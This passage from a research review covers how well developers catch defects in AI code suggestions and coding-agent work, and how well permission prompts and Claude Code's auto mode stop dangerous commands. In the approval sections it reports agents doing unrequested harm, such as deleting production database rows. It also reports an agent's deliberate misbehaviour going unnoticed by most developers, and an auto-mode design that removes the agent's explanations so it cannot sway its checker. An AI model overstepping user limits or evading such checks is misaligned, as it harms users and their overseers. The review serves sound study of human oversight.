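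The tasks probably explain much of the difference between the two experiments' results. In most of Perry and colleagues' tasks, participants risked choosing a library or technique that worked but wasn't safe. Someone without AI had to look up how to do the task and might come across a warning, while someone with AI already had code that ran. In C, the usual mistake is leaving out memory checks, which people also do without AI. Students with AI typed 60% of their code themselves, and that code contained 63% of their vulnerabilities. Perry and colleagues' C task showed no clear difference in security either.

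The experiments also differed in how people received the AI's code and how long they had. People have less reason to reread code when they paste in a complete answer during a two-hour session than when they build a program from short suggestions over two weeks. Neither experiment varied these conditions separately, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

Both studies used models from 2022, so their rates of insecure code are out of date. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* cites a 2023 replication in which the share of insecure suggestions had fallen from about 37% to 27%, and models have improved greatly since. Developers' behavior may have changed less. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) observed 15 professional engineers doing security-related tasks with AI assistants. The assistants still produced code that worked but lacked security measures unless the engineers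 asked for them. Engineers who had trained before AI tools existed didn't reliably do better than those who had always used them.

Developers also do some of their checking after they accept a suggestion. For *Reading Between the Lines* (2022), Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues had 21 programmers watch recordings of their own Copilot sessions and label what they were doing at each moment. One label was for accepting a suggestion without fully checking it, intending to do so later. Waiting can be sensible because a suggestion's grey text is harder to read than the coloured text it becomes once accepted, and because a single line may make sense only with the lines that follow. Counting the later work nearly doubled the researchers' estimate of the time programmers spent dealing with suggestions. Programmers may therefore still catch an error a minute after accepting it, unless they forget to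 go back.

### Planted errors and the Tab key

*To Tab or Not to Tab* (Hutchison, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 55 students in a first-year Java course would catch errors planted in AI code suggestions. The students had an hour for a standard exercise and didn't know about the planted errors. They used Clover, a completion tool the researchers built, which runs on Google's Gemini 3 and suggests one line at a time. The researchers made Clover occasionally suggest a line that didn't fit what the student was doing, such as one that lowers a counter when the program needs to raise it. Each planted line served as an attention check, which students failed if they accepted the line and didn't immediately change or delete it.

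Students who pressed Tab more often tended to fail more checks. The correlation was 0.73, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Hutchison and colleagues suggest that pressing Tab often may be a sign that a student isn't thinking critically about the suggestions.

Students who accept more suggestions may well be worse at catching errors, but much of the correlation between acceptance and failure arises because accepting a planted error counts as failure. If one student accepts 80% of suggestions without reading them and another accepts 20%, also without reading, they will accept about 80% and 20% of the planted errors. Across a class of such students, acceptance and failure would correlate almost perfectly, even though nobody had noticed an error. Measuring recognition requires comparing how often the same student accepts planted lines and genuine ones. A student who accepts 60%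 of the genuine lines and 10% of the planted ones can tell them apart.

Viewing time is a less circular measure. Students looked at a suggestion for 12 seconds on average before doing anything, and those who took longer failed somewhat fewer checks. The correlation was only −0.26, which could be due to chance in a group of 55. A long pause can also mean either careful reading or confusion.

Failing the checks was only weakly correlated with how well students did on the exercise (−0.17). Students ran their programs about 15 times on average, and those who spent less time on each suggestion ran them more often. Some may have accepted suggestions quickly and relied on the tests to expose mistakes. That can work well for errors that soon give a wrong answer, such as a counter that goes down instead of up, but it wouldn't have caught the bookshop bug, which passed every test.

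### Wrong or just unwanted?

The students in that experiment ignored about half of the suggestions. Programmers may ignore a suggestion because it is wrong, but also because they have something else in mind, prefer another style or were about to type the line anyway. Counting every ignored suggestion as a caught error therefore makes people look much more careful than they are.

Sandoval and colleagues traced one common bug in the shopping-list program through the work of 24 students who used AI. The buggy code stored a reference to an item's name instead of a copy, so the name could later disappear from memory. Their figures add up to 230 suggestions containing the bug, of which the students accepted 53. All 24 students handed in code that contained the bug, even though counting every rejection as a catch would give a catch rate of 77%.

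Most of those rejections can't have been catches. The tool made a new suggestion whenever a student paused, so it could suggest the same bug repeatedly. One student saw the same bug 69 times. Some students rejected the buggy suggestion and then typed the same bug themselves.

Few researchers have asked people why they reject completions, but *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) sorted developers' reasons for not adopting a similar kind of suggestion, comments from AI code review tools. The most common reason was that the code reflected a deliberate design decision, and the next was that the comment was wrong. Core developers gave 81 of the 112 rejections based on a design decision, presumably because they knew why the code was written that way. Core and less central developers rejected wrong comments in nearly equal numbers.

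*Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) found that developers rejected 56.3% of the reviews by CodeRabbit, an agentic code review tool. That figure includes both reviews that were wrong and reviews that didn't suit what the developer wanted.

*Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) used industry data to compare accepted and rejected code completions. Acceptance varied with personal coding habits, project preferences and the situation in the editor. The paper uses these patterns in a filter that predicts whether a developer will accept a suggestion before displaying it. Such a filter could prevent many interruptions. It would also raise the acceptance rate without changing how well developers spot errors.

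### Careful judgment of a single line

Because reading whole changes takes so long, some researchers have proposed that developers check short AI-written assertions instead. An assertion is a line of code that specifies what must be true of a function's result and raises an error if it isn't. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali et al., 2026) tested whether people can tell correct assertions from incorrect ones. This experiment provides the best measurement of how well people recognize errors, since participants couldn't reject a line merely because they didn't want it.

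The 86 participants all knew Python, and two thirds were professional developers. Each saw ten short functions, each with a description of what it should do and an AI-written assertion about it. They judged whether each assertion was correct and rated their confidence. About half of the assertions were incorrect, meaning they would fail on a correct result.

| | Incorrect assertions | Correct assertions |
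|---|---|---|
| Participant judged it incorrect | 49% | 26% |
| Participant judged it correct | 51% | 74% |

These programmers rejected 49% of the incorrect assertions and 26% of the correct ones. They could tell the two apart to some extent, but when in doubt they leaned towards accepting.

Participants' confidence didn't predict whether they judged an assertion correctly. It averaged about 4 out of 5 whether their judgments were right or wrong, and whether the assertion itself was correct or incorrect. Experience with programming, Python, assertions or AI tools didn't predict accuracy either.

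The hardest example shows why people miss such errors. The function takes two lists and returns the items they share, each listed once, but the incorrect assertion kept duplicates from the first list. If the lists are 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, the right answer is 1, but the assertion requires 1, 1. Only 10% of the participants who saw this assertion caught the error, while 92% of those who saw the correct one accepted it. Trying a list without duplicates won't reveal the error, just as testing the bookshop with a $60 order won't reveal the error there.

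The averages hide large differences, though. For another function, 82% caught the incorrect assertion but only 18% recognised the correct one. Participants did better when they could match each part of an assertion to a phrase in the description. Matching makes it fairly easy to reject an assertion that omits a stated requirement, but it helps less when the assertion mentions every requirement and gets the logic slightly wrong.

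People who caught an incorrect assertion spent 123 seconds on it on average, compared with 97 for those who accepted it. Think-aloud sessions that Kaufman and colleagues ran with ten other programmers suggest that the extra time often comes after a person becomes suspicious, since someone who notices nothing odd has no particular reason to keep looking. In 18 of the 29 cases where someone judged an assertion incorrect, the programmer worked through an input that would break it, and in 14 of those 18 they did so to confirm a doubt they already had.

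On average, people judged assertions with a plain-English comment no more accurately than assertions without one. Comments that left out part of what the assertion checked seemed to make people less accurate but more confident. People were right 54% of the time with these comments, compared with 63% with no comment, while their confidence rose from 3.99 to 4.25. Their accuracy was significantly lower than with complete comments, but not significantly lower than with no comment. Still, the result fits the worry that an agent's confident summary can make reviewers think they understand the code when they don't.

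In everyday work, the catch rate could be lower than 49%. The participants knew they were looking for errors, and half of the assertions had one. A programmer who accepts suggestions all day expects most to be fine and rarely spends a minute and a half on a line. If only 10 in 100 assertions were wrong and people judged them as they did here, they would catch about 5 of the wrong ones and object to about 23 of the 90 correct ones. Fewer than one objection in five would be justified. Most people would soon object less often and so catch fewer errors.

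On the other hand, a developer with an editor open can run the code, and trying the function on a list with a duplicate would expose the error in seconds. Assertions also pack a lot of logic into one line, so ordinary code may be easier to judge. The incorrect assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Current models would make fewer such mistakes, but the experiment doesn't show whether the remaining ones would be easier or harder to see.

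### A human partner or Copilot

Developers might be just as uncritical of a colleague's suggestions as of an AI's. *From Developer Pairs to AI Copilots* (Welter, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) compared the two. Nineteen computer science students worked on a password manager in Python for 45 minutes, twelve of them in six pairs and seven alone with Copilot. Those working alone had to think aloud. The researchers divided the recordings into episodes in which someone tried to fill a gap in their knowledge, and noted how each one ended. Sometimes the person understood the answer, and sometimes they accepted it on trust, with a remark such as "Fine with me".

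Students working with Copilot often accepted its suggestions with little scrutiny and assumed the code would work, whereas students working with a human partner were more likely to pursue a question until they understood the answer. The share of episodes that ended in trust was more than twice as high with Copilot.

The difference per session was probably smaller. Human pairs had about 35 episodes each and Copilot users had 18. Copilot users accepted things on trust in twice the share of episodes, but they had about half as many episodes, so both groups would have done this about equally often. Copilot users clearly lacked the other conversations, in which partners questioned and explained. At the time, they couldn't easily ask Copilot anything and mostly had to wait for its next suggestion. Today's assistants answer questions readily, so a new comparison might turn out differently.

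The method may also have exaggerated the contrast. People talking to a partner have to show that they have understood, while someone working alone can understand a line and just say "fine". One researcher did most of the labelling, and with only 13 sessions, a few unusual students could shift the result. Trusting a correct suggestion also does no harm, and Welter and colleagues didn't count how many of the accepted suggestions were wrong.

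Copilot's suggestions sometimes revealed the students' errors. Most students forgot that database changes have to be saved with a separate command. In many cases Copilot suggested that command in one function, and the student realised that the other functions needed it too. Human pairs lost track of their question in about one episode in eight, while students working with Copilot almost never did.

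### Experienced developers on their own projects

Studies of students and short exercises may underestimate how well professionals catch errors in code they know. The best data on such professionals come from *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), by Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Most developers used the Cursor editor, including its chat and its agent, so the results cover more than code completions.

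The trial is known for finding that tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed AI had made them 20% faster. That result describes the tools of early 2025 and no longer holds. In a second experiment, which began in August 2025, tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers returning from the first trial and 4% less for new recruits, though both estimates are uncertain enough that AI may have made no difference (METR, 2026).

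METR thinks these figures understate the benefit, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they held back some tasks. In a May survey (METR, 2026), the median estimate was that AI made people three times as fast. METR has doubts about the size of that figure, and the first trial showed how far off such estimates can be.

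In the first trial, developers accepted fewer than 44% of what the AI generated. When they rejected something, they either tried another prompt or gave up and undid the changes. Three quarters of the developers said they read every line of AI-generated code. All the developers said they had needed to modify some of it, and 56% said they often had to make major changes.

According to screen recordings, developers in the trial spent about 9% of their time reviewing and repairing the AI's output when they could use AI. That is about 11 minutes of a two-hour task, which was the average length. At 200 lines an hour, a careful reader gets through about 36 lines in that time, without repairing anything. So unless the AI wrote very little, many of these developers must have read its code faster than that or skipped some of it.

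The developers still seem to have maintained their standards. Becker and colleagues found that, with and without AI, pull requests were of similar quality and developers spent about the same time on changes after a colleague's review. This is only indirect evidence, since nobody planted errors or counted the ones developers missed. The tools were also slow and unreliable enough to keep people alert.

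These developers knew things about their projects that weren't written down anywhere. One explained that a model wouldn't have the information needed to keep a particular line that handled an odd case of backwards compatibility. Someone who knows why a line is there will notice when a suggestion removes it, regardless of how long they have been programming. General experience didn't help people catch incorrect assertions, so familiarity with the particular code may matter more, though neither study tested that directly.

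## How often do developers catch a coding agent's defects in experiments?

Judging single lines of code is a small part of supervising an agent. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people ask a coding agent for whole functions. Participants could read, run and edit the code, and they decided when it was ready to hand over. They fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%.

### The set-up

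Each participant did six short Python tasks, such as adding up what the members of a club owe. They read the requirements and asked the agent for the code, which it put straight into the file. Two of the six functions were correct, two had a silent defect and two had a visible failure. Participants could try their own inputs, question the agent and rewrite anything.

Participants couldn't move on until the code passed the supplied checks, so nobody could submit code that visibly failed. The study therefore gives a catch rate only for silent defects. It doesn't report how often participants objected to correct functions, so there is no false alarm rate to compare with the 39% catch rate.

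The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality, but some trusted the checks anyway. One participant ran the test cases and the checks, saw both pass, and assumed that the solution was correct.

### Where the checking broke down

The researchers used messages, test runs and edits to trace how far each participant got with each silent defect:

| How far the participant got | Cases | Share of the row above |
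|---|---|---|
| Received code with a silent defect | 71 | |
| Did more than run the compulsory checks | 65 | 92% |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 | 62% |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 | 88% |
| Recognised what the evidence meant | 30 | 86% |
| Fixed the defect | 26 | 87% |

Two more participants fixed a defect without a targeted check, which makes 28.

Almost everyone checked something, but in 23 cases the check was generic. People reran the supplied example, or asked the agent to check its code without saying what to look for.

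The billing task, in which the agent's code ignored refunds, shows why generic checks fail. With invented amounts, three possible tests give these results:

| Test | Correct total | Total from the faulty code |
|---|---|---|
| A $40 charge | $40 | $40 |
| A $40 charge and a cancelled $15 charge | $40 | $40 |
| A $40 charge and a $40 refund | $0 | $40 |

Only the refund test reveals the defect, and only to someone who realises that the member should owe nothing. That person still has to correct the refund logic and run the test again.

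In five of the 35 cases (14%) where evidence revealed the problem, the participant looked at the evidence but didn't see the problem. Basili and Selby's testers overlooked wrong output about twice as often in 1985.

If everyone who checked a relevant risk had then fixed the defect, the total fixed would have risen from 28 to 42 of the 71, or 59%. If everyone had checked a relevant risk, and had fixed the defect only as often as in the 40 cases where someone did check, the total would have been about 46, or 65%. So failing to think of the right test left at least as many defects unfixed as all the later mistakes together. The second estimate is probably too high, since people who don't think of the right test may also be worse at reading its result.

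The tracing is approximate. A second researcher independently classified about a quarter of the data on what participants asked and tested, and agreed with the first 75% of the time. A participant who considered the right risk while silently reading the code would also leave little trace.

### Some defects were much harder than others

The catch rate ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task:

| Task | Silent defect | Fixed |
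|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping classes in a room | Also merged classes that ran back to back | 1 of 12 |
| List who attended each class | Left members out of any second class they attended | 3 of 12 |
| Report each machine's current status | Used the first reading listed, not the latest | 4 of 12 |
| Put a waiting list in order | Used a member's first request listed, not the earliest | 5 of 11 |
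| Merge duplicate tags | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different when sorting | 6 of 12 |
| Add up members' bills | Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 |

The hardest defect closely resembles the bookshop bug. The agent wrote "less than or equal to" where the task needed "less than", so a class that started exactly when another ended counted as overlapping with it. Only one person in 12 fixed this, although people spent longer on that task than on billing (an average of 8.7 minutes, compared with 6.1). The billing task named refunds as something to handle, which may have prompted people to test them, whereas back-to-back classes are easier to overlook.

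The 39% therefore depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted. It would be 46% without the class-merging task and 32% without the billing task.

### Who caught more, and when

Participants who rated their Python as advanced fixed 57% of their silent defects, compared with 39% for intermediate programmers and 17% for beginners. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The trend across Python skill levels is plausible, but the percentages are imprecise because there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Kaufman and colleagues found no such advantage for experienced programmers judging assertions, but participants in this experiment could also write tests and repair code, which depend more on skill.

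People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. More time wouldn't necessarily have helped the others, because some of the extra time went on repairs, and people may have slowed down only after something looked wrong. Those who fixed the defect also spent more of their time not typing (62% compared with 43%), presumably because they were reading or thinking. A company that judged supervision by counting keystrokes could easily rate the less effective supervisors higher.

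Participants did two rounds of three tasks. In each round, one function was correct, one had a silent defect and one failed visibly. Between the rounds, participants saw the results of their first three solutions. They fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second.

Participants didn't check more often in the second round, but they interpreted what they found much better. When they had revealing evidence, they recognised the defect in 11 of 15 cases in the first round and 19 of 20 in the second. One participant, who had expected to pass all three tasks but failed one, began to suspect a trap in the questions.

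Practice may also have helped, and the study can't separate its effect from that of feedback because every group got feedback. Developers don't normally get a list of the defects they missed, so the first round's 28% may be the better guide to ordinary work. They might catch more when the work is important, since one participant said that the tasks felt low-stakes and didn't seem to deserve much effort.

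### Confidence was no guide

After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the solution met every requirement. They chose 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 cases (79%) where they left a silent defect in the code. Average confidence was almost as high when they left a defect as when they fixed it (4.12 versus 4.30 in the first round, and 3.94 versus 4.22 in the second).

If a team had tried to save effort by asking a colleague to recheck only solutions whose developers rated their confidence at 3 or below, the colleague would have looked at only nine of the 43 faulty solutions here.

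Asking people how thoroughly they had checked worked a little better. They rated themselves 4.14 out of 5 on average when they fixed the defect and 3.49 when they didn't. Of the 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other, 10 rated themselves more thorough on the one they fixed. But finding a defect may make people feel thorough. The ratings were also useful only for comparing tasks done by the same person, because people who generally rated themselves high didn't check more than those who rated themselves low.

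### Does a visible failure put people on guard?

Dissanayake and colleagues had earlier interviewed 12 AI users, one of whom recalled that a citation to a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it" and reminded them to check more. The experiment tested whether a failed check would likewise make people check more on the next task.

Participants fixed about four in ten silent defects whether these came before or after the visible failure in the same round, so seeing the failure first made no clear difference overall. But they fixed 12 of 24 when the silent defect came immediately after the failure, and 1 of 11 when they did one task with correct code in between.

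If one success is enough to make people relax, automation complacency can set in very quickly, but the evidence for this is thin. The 11 cases come from only six people, and different tasks fell in different positions. The researchers adjusted for task difficulty and still found a significant difference (p = 0.020), so difficulty probably isn't the whole explanation. But with so few people, one or two careless participants could account for the difference.

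The paper also reports a catch rate of 40% after a visible failure, which is 14 of 35, but the catches it lists for the two groups, 12 and 1, add up to only 13. If the missing catch belongs to the smaller group, that group's rate doubles from 9% to 18%.

The comparison with defects that came before a visible failure also has a problem. Participants saw the three kinds of code in the same order in both rounds, and everyone had seen a visible failure by the end of the first. Half of the "before" cases, those in the second round, therefore came after a visible failure.

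### From the laboratory to real work

Two thirds of the agent's functions were wrong when participants received them. People tend to miss more errors when errors are rare, so developers whose agent is usually right might catch fewer than 39% of its errors. Each task was also a single short function, whereas a reviewer has far more places to look in a change that touches 20 files.

On the other hand, developers working on their own projects know what they asked for and have to deal with any defects they miss. They may also have colleagues and better tests. Most of the participants (23 of 36) were intermediate programmers, and none was older than 35, so the study can't show how often senior engineers catch defects.

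The agent's edits also appeared in the file all at once, so participants couldn't watch the agent work or interrupt it, and they could take as long as they liked. The experiment therefore measures how well people check code during a session with an agent, but not whether they would have noticed the same defects while the agent was working.

These defects all imitated honest mistakes. *Coding With "Enemy"* (2026) instead tested whether developers would detect deliberate misbehaviour by an agent they were working with, and 94% of more than 100 developers did not.

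### How much people understand of an agent's work

A developer has to understand roughly what the agent has done to recognise that a line is wrong. *Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) compared how well developers understood the work of two kinds of tool. Twenty students who regularly used GitHub Copilot, but had never used a coding agent, spent 40 minutes with Copilot and 40 with an agent called OpenHands, fixing bugs, adding features or analysing data from the web.

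Of the 20 participants, 55% said they understood Copilot's output better than the agent's. With so few people, that preference could be due to chance (p = 0.07), and participants were judging their own understanding, but their comments make the result believable. One said that the agent's output "seemed kind of hidden". Another had to ask the agent whether it had deleted most of the functions in a file, and why.

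It is reasonable to ask an agent why it did something, but the answer comes from the same agent whose work is being checked. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that an agent's explanation of its own actions is wrong 10% of the time.

Participants still completed 60% of tasks correctly with the agent, compared with 25% with Copilot. OpenHands had failed to solve most of these tasks alone in an earlier evaluation, so the students' feedback may explain why it succeeded here. But Chen and colleagues didn't run the agent alone under the same conditions, so it might have solved some of those tasks without help. The models date from spring 2025, and current ones would probably need less help.

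Among people who solved the task, the average time they spent fell from 25.1 minutes with Copilot to 12.5 with the agent. The 12.5 minutes include only the time between the agent stopping and starting again, when the person read the result and wrote the next message, and exclude any time spent watching the agent work. Including the agent's working time, the average was 27.9 minutes, so a person who watched the whole run would have saved no time compared with Copilot.

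A later experiment, *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), directly tested how well students understood their own programs. Fifty-four computer science students built a variant of noughts and crosses for the web. Half used an agent that edited their code. The others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Each student then answered up to 12 questions about their own program, such as which functions it contained and what would happen if a certain line changed.

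The agent users had finished sooner and produced more accurate programs, but they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions, a gap researchers usually call large. Some said they saw no need to review the agent's changes because they could preview the page and see that it worked.

The way students reviewed the agent's changes also seemed to matter. The six who let changes through by sending the next prompt answered 62% of the questions correctly, while the seven who accepted changes file by file answered 78%. These groups were small, and the students who reviewed file by file had also done better on a quiz before the experiment. They still scored below the average for chatbot users.

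The students couldn't see their code while answering, apart from the snippets in the questions. A reviewer has the code on the screen, so forgetting which functions it contains may do little harm. The experiment also didn't count how many of the agent's errors people caught. But a developer who can't predict what changing a line would do will probably struggle to notice when the agent changes it wrongly.

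Agents don't always improve correctness as they did in Chen and colleagues' study. In *From Assistants to Agents*, Appelt and Glauben (2026) gave 24 developers tasks in unfamiliar existing code and compared Copilot's question-and-answer mode with its agent mode. The agent cut the average time by 62%, but the code was not significantly more correct. The developers also moved from working with the tool to passively supervising it.

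### Nobody seems to have compared watching with reviewing

A literature search found no fair test of whether watching a coding agent in real time helps developers catch its defects. Such a test would randomly assign developers either to watch the agent work, with the power to interrupt it, or to see only the finished change. Both groups would get the same planted defects, along with some correct work so that researchers could count false alarms.

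*Vibe-GUIDE* (2026), a trial with 16 developers, comes close to comparing oversight of an agent's changes during the run with oversight afterwards. It studied both, but it assigned developers to work with or without a graphical display of the project, so it can't show which time was better for checking.

Experiments with other kinds of agents come closer to answering this question. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) had 48 people supervise a simulated agent that filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did every kind of task twice, once checking the work only at the end and once with the agent also pausing for checks along the way. With the extra checks, people finished 13.5% sooner, and 39 of the 48 preferred having them.

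The time saved comes mostly from having less to redo. Suppose an agent takes ten steps and makes a mistake in step 3 that spoils everything after it. If the person checks only at the end, the agent has to redo eight steps. If the person also checks after step 5, it has to redo three. Each check takes time even when nothing is wrong, so frequent checks pay off only if errors are common enough. At 95% accuracy per step, the chance of at least one error in ten steps is

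1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

Zhou and colleagues used a model of these tradeoffs to decide when the agent should pause. They assumed that a person who checks a result can tell whether it is right, which is often untrue of silent defects. Their main results are about time and preference, so they don't show whether people caught more errors. The agent also stopped and waited, so nobody had to keep up with it.

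A different problem appeared in their preliminary study with eight people. In three runs of the cooking game, participants saw that something had gone wrong but couldn't find the first mistake. The agent had kept working, and they had expected it to correct itself. A developer watching a coding agent could easily make the same assumption, since agents often fix their own errors a few steps later.

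In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four ways of supervising agents that operate websites, again with 48 people. The choice of strategy more reliably affected how often people encountered a problematic action than how well they corrected one they could see. Plan-based strategies were associated with fewer problematic actions, but they didn't improve people's interventions to the same extent.

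Following such agents live can be difficult even when everything is on the screen. Eight participants in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) said they switched between the agent's written plan and the browser, and often missed actions because the page changed too fast. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues watched 12 people run several web tasks at once. One participant ordered a pizza with two side dishes and believed the agent's log, which listed three items added to the cart, although the browser showed only two.

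A reliable comparison for coding agents would need to be much larger than any of these studies. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a 40% catch rate from a 50% one takes nearly 400 planted defects in each group. The total across both groups would be more than ten times the number Dissanayake and colleagues had. If the true rates were 40% and 60%, about 100 defects in each group would be enough.

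## Does approving each step stop dangerous actions?

A developer who misses a bug in an agent's code can usually fix it later. If the agent deletes a production database (the one real customers depend on), the data may be lost permanently. Step approval is meant to prevent such actions by making the agent wait for permission before it acts. The person still has to read the prompt and recognise the danger.

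### What a permission prompt shows

Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code shows an example of the approval prompt for running a project's tests. The prompt contains a short description ("Run the test suite"), the exact command and the question "Do you want to proceed?" The user can approve the command, approve it and skip the prompt for similar commands, approve it and switch to auto mode, or refuse. Most commands that only read files run without a prompt.

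If a user picks "Don't ask again" when Claude Code asks to run a command, Claude Code saves the answer as a rule for all future sessions on the same project. Someone who does this to get rid of a tiresome prompt is also approving commands the agent will run in later sessions.

Suppose the bookshop agent is about to delete old test data but has mistaken the database of real orders for the test copy. The prompt might show the description "Reset the test data", followed by a command that names the real database. Because the agent wrote the description, it would repeat the mistake, and only the database name in the command would alert the developer.

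*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that approval prompts show commands but not their effects on the user's files. For example, a prompt to run a setup script names the script but doesn't show what is in it. Uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of the 290 problem reports in the paper. In 80 reports, including some of those 31, users had let the agent act without asking because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session.

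### One dangerous command per session

For a study published in August 2026, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran even if the tester approved it.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Auto mode, in which a second AI model checks actions in the user's place, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that testers had approved, while testers refused only 6 that it allowed. The other figures in this table follow from those:

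| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. That is six more than auto mode would have stopped alone, a gain of about half a percentage point. If each tester answered 30 prompts, those six extra catches took more than 31,000 answers.

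The testers did worse on the commands that auto mode missed, which is where a second check is most useful. They refused 5% of the commands that auto mode allowed and 15% of those it blocked. If human and automated misses were unrelated, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, but they refused only 6. Both probably misclassified some of the same commands as harmless.

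Auto mode may have done better partly because its checking model doesn't see the agent's explanations of its actions. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), the model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't use them to persuade the model to make a bad decision. A person answering an approval prompt does see the agent's description, and may read nothing else.

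Testers also refused a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Anthropic calls this approval fatigue, meaning that people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention. Some of the drop could instead be because people who click quickly get through more prompts, so they may make up more of the group that reached 50. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared.

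Fatigue during the session also explains few of the misses. If testers had kept up their early refusal rate of 17%, they would have refused about 179 dangerous commands instead of 143, and still approved 874. Most people approved the dangerous command even early in the session, perhaps because years of clicking through other software's dialogs had already made approving a habit.

### Why a high approval rate proves little

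Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% that Anthropic reported in March. Most prompts are for harmless commands that a careful person would also approve, so a high approval rate alone isn't evidence of carelessness. The rate may have risen because users became less careful or because the agent proposed fewer commands that anyone would object to.

The planted command is better evidence because we know the testers should have refused it. They refused 13.6% of the dangerous prompts, more than four times the rate of about 3% at which users refuse everyday prompts, which suggests that they weren't approving entirely at random. This comparison is rough because the two groups are different, and Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands.

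Approval rates also leave out every action that never produced a prompt. Users have no chance to reject these actions before they run, even dangerous ones. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and Anthropic considers many of those rules equivalent to allowing any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts turned off.

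### Plans get many more rejections

Claude Code can also present a plan before it edits anything. Users reject 39% of these plans, 13 times the rate for permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely.

Users who reject a plan have probably read at least some of it. The menu's option for rejecting a plan is "No, keep planning", which Anthropic's documentation describes as a way to tell the agent what to change, and that is hard to do without reading any of the plan.

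But a rejected plan may have nothing wrong with it. If the bookshop agent proposes writing the $50 limit into the delivery code, the developer might prefer to keep it in a settings file that other staff can edit, even though either would work. The developer might also reject a plan so they can add a requirement they had forgotten. A command that runs the tests leaves less room for taste, so people have fewer reasons to refuse it. Plans may also contain more real errors than single commands. Because the plans had no planted errors, we can't turn the 39% into a catch rate to compare with the 13.6%.

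### How far to trust the study

Anthropic sells Claude Code, benefits when people let the agent work for longer, and published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. That doesn't make the figures wrong, but the company chose the task, the commands and what to report. The sampling error on the 13.6% is only about two percentage points either way. A bigger uncertainty is whether the testers behaved like developers at work.

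The testers were working in a throwaway project, where a destructive command does no real damage, so approving one may have seemed a reasonable way to get through a paid session. Developers might look harder at a command that could delete their own work or their customers' data. On the other hand, people who know that someone is evaluating them may take extra care. The test commands were also clearly dangerous, while a real mistake, such as a routine command aimed at the wrong database, could be harder to notice.

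Auto mode's score may also depend on which commands are used to test it. In March, Anthropic tested an earlier version of the check on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. The check missed 17% of them, compared with 11% of the planted commands in August. With only 52 actions, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%, so the difference between the two results may be due to chance.

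In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checking model had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. Users know what they agreed to, so someone working on their own project might catch more of these than the testers did. The finding that people add only six catches in 1,053 may therefore understate how many real users would add.

In the March tests, the full check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. A quicker, more cautious version missed only 6.6% of the 52 real oversteps but wrongly blocked 8.5% of the ordinary actions.

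Anthropic's second comparison uses real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. A model graded how much harm the agent had done and whether the user had asked for it. The agent did serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

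These percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they can't show which mode causes less harm overall. For example, if the system flagged 100 of 10,000 manual sessions, 6.3% of those would be about six harmful sessions. If it flagged 300 of 10,000 auto mode sessions, 2.4% would be about seven. Auto mode would then cause slightly more harm despite its lower percentage.

Users also chose their own mode. People who work on production systems may prefer manual approval because mistakes there can do more damage, and they would have more opportunities to cause serious harm in either mode. Some harmful actions in manual sessions may also have run under a saved rule, without prompting the user.

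The day after Anthropic published the study, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison agreed that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he pointed out that auto mode still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that auto mode also protects users from malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads.

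### Independent experiments

No independent team appears to have repeated the study with developers. Two smaller experiments tested similar decisions outside programming, and people refused far more of the bad requests than in the original study.

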